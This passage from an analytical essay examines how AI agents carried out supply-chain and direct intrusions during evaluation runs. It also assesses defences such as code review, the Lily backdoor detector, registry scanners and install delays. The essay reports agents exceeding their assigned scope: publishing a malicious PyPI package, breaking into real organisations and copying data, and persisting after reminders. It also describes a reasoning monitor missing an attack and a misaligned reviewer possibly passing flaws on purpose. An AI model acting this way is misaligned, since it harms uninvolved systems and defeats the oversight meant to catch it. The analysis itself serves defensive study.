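| Duration | 34.5 hours | Between about 10 and 34 hours | Two days for the main flood; further uploads until June 18 | About four and a half days |
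| Agents | One in the most serious run | One | A group of unknown size | About 700 |
| Result | No malicious code accepted | Ran on 15 real systems; opened one company's database | Over 2,000 packages; ran code on documentation servers; result of key theft unknown | Entered internal systems and copied data |
| What stopped it | A student's warning and the maintainer's refusal | PyPI removed the package; the session later timed out | RubyGems closed registration, which stopped the main flood | Apparently nothing before the agents had copied the data |

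### Persistence without patience

Neither supply-chain attempt was a slow infiltration. Unlike Jia Tan, the AISI agent didn't try to become a trusted contributor before it proposed malicious code. Its run shows that an agent can do several of the jobs in an operation like xz within a day and a half, but not that it can gain a maintainer's trust any faster.

However, the agents kept trying after repeated failures. Anthropic investigated this by replaying parts of the PyPI run with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The agent stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which an agent continues a course of action mainly because it has already started.

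This kind of momentum could help an attacker's agent pursue one goal for a long time, which is part of being patient, but it could also keep the agent working on a bad plan. The roughly 1,300 actions Mythos 5 took to publish its package are therefore poor evidence that it judged this route better than the alternatives.

The agents in the tests also could not wait for months. In the earlier model of waiting, the end of a run counts as a hazard. If runs last 34.5 hours on average and could end at any moment, the hazard rate is about 250 a year and an agent has less than a 1% chance of lasting a week, which gives it good reason to choose a quick route.

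### What many agents added

Having many agents helped most in the direct attack. Hugging Face reconstructed 17,600 actions, about 160 an hour, for an average of 25 in total by each of the 700 agents. Malwarebytes reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up, so one agent's discovery could help the rest.

The RubyGems registry responded quickly to the large number of packages, closing registration on the second day of the main flood. The agents published five more packages in late May and 83 in June, and Kitts and colleagues list no similar response to either batch. Small numbers also drew less attention in the six-account GitHub campaign.

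The incidents also suggest that catching one AI can expose others. After its security team noticed one suspicious run, AISI stopped all the others within an hour and then reviewed all 122 runs. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and found three incidents the next day. An AI running on its developer's computers could therefore be discovered because another company's AI had been caught.

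But Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 runs, missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Its second search covered about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that, according to the researchers, OpenAI had not told RubyGems about its agents' role before September. Willison concludes that OpenAI either failed to find the incident in its records or chose not to disclose it. If OpenAI failed to find it, the chance that one discovery exposes the rest (*k*) may be lower than one would expect for AIs whose developer records everything they do.

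### Why the agents took these routes

Both agents that tried to corrupt software wanted access to a single target, not to a large number of computers. Each had found what looked like evidence that its target would install a particular piece of software, and tried to corrupt or supply it. Anyone else who installed the code would have been an accidental victim, and in the PyPI case, none of the 15 systems was the target. The incidents therefore support a narrower claim, that an agent may corrupt software when it believes this will get it into a particular system.

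The AISI agent may also have turned to the supply chain because the direct route appeared closed. Gooding reports that a mistake in the prompt put the intended first target out of bounds in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs. This fits Isosceles's prediction that attackers will turn to the supply chain when direct exploitation becomes harder. The support is weak, because AISI found that agents in some other runs also took unsanctioned actions despite having the instructions they needed.

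Only one of Anthropic's four incidents, the PyPI case, involved corrupted software. In the other three, which covered six runs, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems directly. In two of these, the company's July account describes simple methods, such as using exposed credentials. Four of the six runs attacked the same organisation, so they are not six independent choices, but they suggest that agents often take an easy direct route when they find one.

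Published incidents probably overstate how often agents choose the supply chain, because anyone can inspect a public registry or a project's discussion page. PyPI caught the malicious package within an hour, but neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed the intrusion into its systems.

### Agents that were trying to finish a task

None of these agents seems to have been aiming for lasting access to many computers. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned exercises. These agents' routes are therefore weak evidence of which route a misaligned AI with longer-term aims would choose.

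It is also unclear whether the agents thought the internet they were using was real. Mythos 5 repeatedly described it as a simulation during the PyPI run. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this and called its incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. By September, it had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards believing in a simulation and that its behaviour was reckless. Adding clues that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might be, but did not significantly change its actions. However, plainly stating that the systems were real did stop the model from uploading the package by its original route.

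AISI is similarly unsure when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If an agent believes its victims are simulated, its willingness to take a conspicuous route is weak evidence of how it would weigh the risk of exposure in a real attack. There is somewhat clearer evidence on whether agents in the Hugging Face case knew they were exceeding their task. METR (2026) and Redwood Research found that some agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was out of scope.

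The safeguards were also weaker than those on public products. AISI and Anthropic tested models without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. OpenAI says that the Hugging Face attack was mainly the work of an internal research prototype it never intended to release, and that the models ran without the company's usual cyber safeguards. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they used ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software.

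These safeguards would make it harder for criminals to repeat the attacks with public models. They are less reassuring about a misaligned AI in a developer's own test environment, where the filters may be off. Anthropic found that a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the PyPI attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Giving a monitor more to read therefore doesn't always make an operation easier to catch.

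Newer models take harmful actions less often, but they still take them. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case.

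Those rates measure willingness to break the rules, not preference between routes. To test preference, researchers could build a sealed network where an agent can either attack machines directly by exploiting flaws or corrupt an update, with both routes known to work. They could then vary how many machines the agent needs, how long it has and how easily defenders notice it. If agents chose the update more often as they needed more machines, that would be direct evidence for the argument. If they chose it only when the researchers blocked direct attacks, the supply chain would look more like a fallback.

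## Review by people and by AI

The AISI agent's change failed because a student read it closely and the maintainer listened to him. Premise 5 is that this kind of review, together with defenders' own AI, does not cancel the advantage attackers gain from AI. Whether that is true depends on how often anyone reviews new code and what they miss.

### How much dependency code anyone reads

*Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (Imtiaz and Williams, 2022) examined the ten latest updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries, including npm and PyPI. It traced the changed lines back to each project's public code and checked whether anyone except the author had reviewed them. Only 9.0% of the packages had every update fully reviewed. In 52.5% of the updates, reviewers had covered some but not all of the changes.

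These figures are four years old and count only reviews that left a record on GitHub. A project with one maintainer will usually score badly however careful that person is, because nobody else is there to review the code. The figures also measure review by the people who make the software, and users presumably read much less of the code.

About a fifth of the updates (20.1%) contained at least one file that did not appear in the project's public code. These files can be harmless, since many projects generate some files automatically when they build a release. But a reviewer who reads only the public code won't see them, and part of the xz backdoor reached users in such a file.

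Reviewers also let through flaws in code that they do look at. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 security-related changes that AI agents had proposed to fairly popular GitHub projects. An automatic scanner flagged at least one new weakness in 15.4% of them. Projects merged 52.4% of the changes, including many of the flagged ones, and often rejected others for reasons such as missing tests or inactive discussion. Some of the warnings may be wrong, but reviewers often seem to decide on grounds other than security.

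### The Minnesota experiment

In the best-known test of human reviewers, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent patches to the developers of the Linux kernel under two false names in August 2020. The test became a scandal in 2021. Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, explain that they picked three minor bugs and wrote a fix for each that would also have turned a harmless weakness into a real flaw. Each patch was under five lines long. As soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, the researchers would point out the flaw and supply a correct fix. They say none of the bad patches entered Linux.

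Wu and Lu's account implies that maintainers first approved the bad patches. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board (2021) reviewed the emails one by one for its *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* and found instead that developers recognised all three incorrect patches as incorrect. Developers accepted a fourth patch, but it was valid because the researchers had misunderstood the code they were trying to break. The fifth was apparently an honest fix mistakenly sent under a false name, and the maintainer ignored it because developers already knew the name was false. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings*, the University of Minnesota (2021) accepts the board's findings, apart from one missing email address.

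Catching all three planted flaws is a good result but weak evidence, because a reviewer who catches only half of such flaws would still catch three in a row one time in eight. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, quoting LWN, reports that developers rejected some of the patches for reasons other than the planted bug. The kernel also has far more reviewers than most projects.

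Better evidence came from a later review of the university's patches. In April 2021 its researchers sent some new, poor patches, and the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman suspected another experiment. He asked developers to stop accepting the university's work, and volunteers re-reviewed 435 of its earlier commits, nearly all of them ordinary bug fixes. They found that 349 were correct, 39 were wrong and still needed fixing, and 25 had been wrong until other developers fixed them. Reviewers had therefore accepted flawed code in about 15% of these commits, apparently without anyone intending the flaws. A planted flaw that resembles an honest mistake would face the same kind of review.

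Critics condemned the experiment mainly because the maintainers had not agreed to take part. *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, a letter from security professionals and academics to the conference that had accepted the paper, objected that the researchers had experimented on people. Wu and Lu had not asked the university's ethics board beforehand, and it ruled only afterwards that the work was not human research. The Technical Advisory Board also objected to the false names, because Linux contributors must agree to a legal statement about their work. It was particularly bitter that one maintainer had spent time teaching what looked like a beginner, when the sender knew the patch was bad.

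The researchers withdrew the paper, and the university apologised for an "inappropriately designed" project. The reaction has probably discouraged others from repeating the test, which may be one reason so little is known about how often human reviewers catch planted flaws. A project could get better figures fairly by agreeing in advance to receive test patches at unannounced times.

### Many eyes or luck

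*Original Sin of npm* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the common claim among open-source developers that public code is safer because so many people can read it. Half of the flaws in npm packages became public about 71 months (almost six years) or longer after the first vulnerable version appeared. However, those flaws are honest mistakes, and someone may have found a flaw well before it became public.

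People mostly discovered the best-known attacks by noticing odd behavior rather than by reading code. Freund noticed slow logins, and developers exposed event-stream after seeing an odd warning. Each discovery was lucky, but a program with enough users is likely to have one who notices, as Isosceles said of OpenSSH. In the LiteLLM attack, PyPI received 13 user reports during more than 119,000 downloads of the bad versions, or roughly one report for every 9,200 downloads. At that rate, a bad release with 1,000 downloads would have about a 10% chance of drawing any report.

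The rate also depends on what the malicious code does. *CHASE* (2026) describes a PyPI package that stole passwords and keys for Amazon's cloud service. It was available from March 2021 until November 2024, and people downloaded it 37,100 times. At LiteLLM's rate, about four users would have reported it. Chance discovery therefore protects users fairly well from widespread, conspicuous attacks but rather poorly from quiet ones in obscure packages.

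AI makes this luck more useful, because a person who notices something odd no longer needs Freund's skills to investigate it. Callum McMahon, who reported the LiteLLM malware, turned to Claude, as the student in the AISI case did. He used it to confirm that the package was malicious and to find out whom to tell at PyPI (Willison, 2026).

### Checking behaviour before merging

An automated check can examine every change without waiting for anyone to become suspicious. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, built one called Lily, which looks for backdoors by comparing how a program behaves before and after a change. It watches system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file, start another program or use the network. The check works as follows:

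1. Lily runs the new version on test inputs saved from earlier checks and records which combinations of system calls are normal.
2. For ten minutes, a fuzzer feeds the new version altered inputs, and Lily looks for any that produce a combination outside that record.
3. Lily gives each such input to the old version. If the old version behaves the same way, the change is not responsible. If it behaves differently, Lily raises an alarm and points to the changed lines involved.

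In 2011, for example, attackers replaced a release of vsFTPd, a file-transfer server, with one that gave complete control to anyone whose username contained a smiley face. Lily finds an input with the smiley, detects that the program opens a network connection and starts a command shell, and confirms that the previous release does neither. The two releases differ by 1,407 lines in five files, and Lily's report identifies seven lines in one file.

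Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 programs, running every check 20 times because fuzzing is partly random.

| | Single commits | Whole releases |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored versions tested | 13 | 50 |
| Runs that detected the backdoor | 90% | 83% |
| Honest versions tested | 432 | 50 |
| Runs that raised a false alarm | 0.2% | 4.3% |

Lily caught each backdoor in at least one of its 20 runs, so a project that ran it more than once would miss fewer backdoors but get more false alarms. Kokkonis and colleagues conclude that Lily would probably have stopped three real attacks, which include the one on vsFTPd but not the one on xz.

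The results are likely to be worse outside this test. Most of the backdoors came from a collection built for testing such tools, and all 13 programs were already set up for fuzzing. Even so, the fuzzer reached only about 32% of the changed lines on average. Lily searches for hidden functions, not for planted bugs that look like ordinary mistakes.

AI reviewers are better suited to such bugs because they read the code itself. The Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko* describes an AI system that reviews every patch sent to the kernel's main mailing list. In a test on 1,000 recent bug fixes, it found 53.6% of the original bugs, all of which human reviewers had missed. Those bugs were accidental, but *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that three AI reviewers caught 85% to 91% of the bugs that AI agents had planted. The reviewers missed more when the attacker spread the change over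 real project history.

### A million honest changes

Almost every change is honest, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. A check with a rate of 0.2% raises 2,000 for every million honest changes. The table shows how many of the check's alarms would be real if it also caught 90% of malicious changes.

| Malicious changes per million honest ones | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
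|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 2,000 | 31% |
| 100 | 90 | 2,000 | 4% |
| 10 | 9 | 2,000 | 0.4% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth for patches to trusted projects, but the last seems more plausible than the first. If the last row is right, someone would have to look into about 220 alarms to find one attack. Checking the 2,000 false alarms at half an hour each would take one person about six months of full-time work.

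How much this matters depends on who reviews the alarms. Jia Tan and Collin made 687 commits to xz between early 2023 and the discovery of the backdoor. A false-alarm rate of 0.2% would have produced one or two false alarms in over a year, which even an exhausted volunteer could handle. The danger for a small project is that a maintainer who has only seen false alarms will dismiss a real one. Central reviewers have the opposite problem of too many alarms. A Linux distribution that checked 30,000 updated packages with Lily would get about 1,290 false alarms at the 4.3% rate for releases.

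Lily's false alarms are at least concentrated in a few commits. Of the 432 honest commits, 425 never caused one, and most of the alarms came from very large merges in a single project. Its reports are also short, usually pointing to fewer than a dozen lines, which should make false alarms quicker to dismiss.

### Scanning at the registry

False alarms are less of a problem at package registries because malicious uploads are more common there. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scanner that its developers set to raise false alarms on 0.1% of harmless packages. The scanner checked 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days, and on an average day it found about two and a half malicious packages and raised two false alarms. More than half of its alarms were real, even though only about one package in 1,000 was malicious. *MalGuard* (2025) flagged 144 of 64,348 uploads, of which 113 were malicious.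 Most of the others were packages that developers had uploaded as tests. These results don't show how many malicious packages either scanner missed.

*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 tools on 6,420 packages known to be malicious and 7,288 popular, benign ones. The best tool scored about 96% on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. Among the rest, some found almost every malicious package and others fewer than half. Only about half of the least precise tool's warnings were correct.

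These scores may not last. Guo and colleagues found that 80.3% of the malicious packages made no attempt to evade detection, which they attribute to npm not requiring a scan before publication. If npm did require one, attackers would presumably try harder to evade it. Tools that learn from old malware also become less effective quickly. One tool's score fell from 87% to 39% between 2021 and 2023 as attackers changed how they wrote their code.

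Scanning packages takes little computing time. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that its scanner took about 34 seconds per package. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook says developers published 3.9 million new files on PyPI in 2025. If each file took 34 seconds, five computers running all day could keep up. But PyPI has only one full-time safety engineer, helped by a few volunteers and outside researchers, so very few people can check what a scanner finds.

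PyPI staff still respond quickly to malware reports. In 2025 they handled more than 2,000, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day (PyPI, 2025). Those times are measured from when someone files a report, so they exclude the years that a malicious package can go unnoticed. In the LiteLLM case, the first report took slightly longer to arrive than PyPI then took to block the package, so a faster response from staff could have prevented at most half of the exposure. A scanner that flagged the package on upload could have prevented much of the rest.

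Malicious packages can still get many downloads before removal. The scanner in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found 219 malicious packages among 8,249 new ones over three months. People or automated systems had downloaded the malicious packages 39,420 times, an average of 180 each. The scanner also found more than 4,500 malicious packages on the main mirrors, which are copies of PyPI that other organisations run. Users of a mirror may therefore keep installing a package after PyPI has removed it.

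### What a delay stops

The last chance to stop a bad release is just before a user's tools install it. A cooldown of *D* days protects that user if someone catches the release and the registry removes it within *D* days of publication. The table applies this test to several attacks.

| Attack | Time before discovery or removal | One-day delay | Seven-day delay | 60-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
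| chalk and debug | About 2 hours | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| LiteLLM | About 2.5 hours | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| axios | About 3 hours | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| nx (2025) | 4 to 5 hours | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| xz | 33 days | No | No | Stops it |
| event-stream | About ten weeks | No | No | No |
| PyPI credential thief | Over three and a half years | No | No | No |

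The nx timing comes from Christian Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns*. The table has no times between five hours and 33 days, so in these cases a one-day delay does as well as a seven-day one. Other attacks do fall in that range, and a week leaves a margin for weekends and slow responses. But a much longer delay would also keep ordinary improvements from users for months.

A delay protects only the people who use it. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot. Between July 2025 and April 2026, 135 of them (9%) turned on its delay. If all users had adopted the delay at that rate, it would have cut the reach of a quick attack by less than a tenth. Dependabot's later three-day default has probably cut it by much more. The study's results suggest that people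 follow their tools' advice. Of the 75 projects known to have adopted the delay purely for security, 43 did so after a warning from an automatic checker, and seven days was by far the most common setting.

Package managers, the tools developers use to install packages, have added similar settings. Willison dates npm's to February 2026. *Package managers need to cool down* quotes an argument for having them everywhere because a delay gives humans time to respond to automated attacks. The delay helps against an AI attacker, whose speed matters much less if nobody installs its release until the next week.

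Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait rely on others to install first and get hurt, and that if everyone waited, nobody would discover the attacks. The LiteLLM figures suggest that this would become a problem only if almost everyone waited. The first report came after 79 minutes. If 90% of users had been waiting and reports had arrived a tenth as fast, it would have come after about 13 hours. With 99% waiting, it would have taken five and a half days, still within a week. Security companies also examine new packages without waiting for users, as the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package showed.

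A more serious weakness is that scanners and delays do little to stop a patient insider. Datadog points out that its own scanner can detect malicious packages only when it has rules for the signs an attacker leaves, and that accidental flaws in published packages pass through any delay. A planted flaw that looks accidental would pass too, so defenders depend mainly on review before merging to stop slow infiltration.

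### Who gains from cheap AI review

Google pays for Linux's AI reviewer, but most projects have no such sponsor. At the $420 per agent workday estimated earlier, ten minutes of review would cost about $9, so spending that long on each of those 687 commits to xz would have cost about $6,000. That is a small sum for a company, but Collin maintained xz without pay.

Lily is similarly biased towards established projects because it needs a fuzzing set-up. Google's free fuzzing service had helped fix flaws in about 1,000 projects by August 2023, while about 7 million projects have a single maintainer.

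Yet small projects have the most to gain from AI review if someone else pays for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that human reviewers catch 50% of planted flaws, an AI reviewer catches 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Adding the AI reviewer would raise the share caught from 50% to 95% in a project with human reviewers, and from zero to 90% in a project with nobody to review the maintainer's work.

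That improvement depends on who reads the warnings. If Calpad's author hands the project to an attacker posing as a contributor, the attacker becomes the only person who sees the warnings and can dismiss them. Kokkonis and colleagues therefore suggest that the site hosting the code should run Lily as an independent service and show its warnings to everyone. Users could also pay for reviews themselves. Wardbook's makers could have an AI check each new version of Calpad, and if they shared the result, other companies that depend on Calpad would not have to repeat the check.

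If sponsors paid for review of only the 20 prime projects in Nealon's study, an infiltrator could still turn to a less widely installed package with a single maintainer. Even this partial review would reduce what an attacker seeking broad access can gain, but a small package may be enough for a spy who needs only one company's network.

### Repeated attempts

A reviewer that misses one planted flaw in ten seems likely to eventually miss one from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the attacker has about an even chance of at least one success in seven attempts and a 90% chance in 22.

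But a project may realise that a rejected change was malicious and ban whoever sent it. Let *m* be the chance that the reviewer misses the flaw, and *g* the chance that the project recognises a caught flaw as deliberate. An attacker who keeps trying until it succeeds or gets banned then succeeds with probability:

*m* / [*m* + (1 − *m*)*g*]

With *m* at 10%, the attacker succeeds 10% of the time if the project recognises every caught flaw as deliberate, 18% if it recognises half, and 53% if it recognises one in ten. Whether repeated attempts eventually get past a reviewer therefore depends on how the project responds to the flaws it catches. The Minnesota experiment suggests that *g* can be low. Developers caught the bad patches but treated at least one sender as a beginner and, as a healthy project should with beginners, offered help.

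AI review can raise the price of a successful infiltration considerably. The earlier estimate, which assumed no AI review, was $2.1 million per success. If review stopped 90% of otherwise successful infiltrations and the project banned the attacker each time, the price would rise to $21 million. If the project recognised only one in ten caught flaws as deliberate, the infiltrator could usually stay and try again, and the price would be about $4 million. Good review can therefore cancel the saving from cheap labour, but only if the project uses it and follows up on what it finds.

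As with parallel infiltrations, attempts may fail or succeed together, because the same AI reviewer may well give the same change the same verdict each time. But an attacker with access to the same model could test changes in private, so that projects would not see the failed attempts. Projects can guard against this by adding a different kind of reviewer, such as a person or a behaviour check like Lily. Using a different model would also help if the attacker were a misaligned AI, because a reviewer built on that same AI might let the flaw through on purpose.

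Raising *g* is hard because honest contributors make by accident the same mistakes that attackers make on purpose. A project can keep a record of each contributor's rejected changes and recheck the accepted ones when a pattern appears, as the kernel developers did in 2021. A stricter rule, such as banning anyone who sends one flawed patch, would have kept out many of the 349 correct commits among the Minnesota group's 435.
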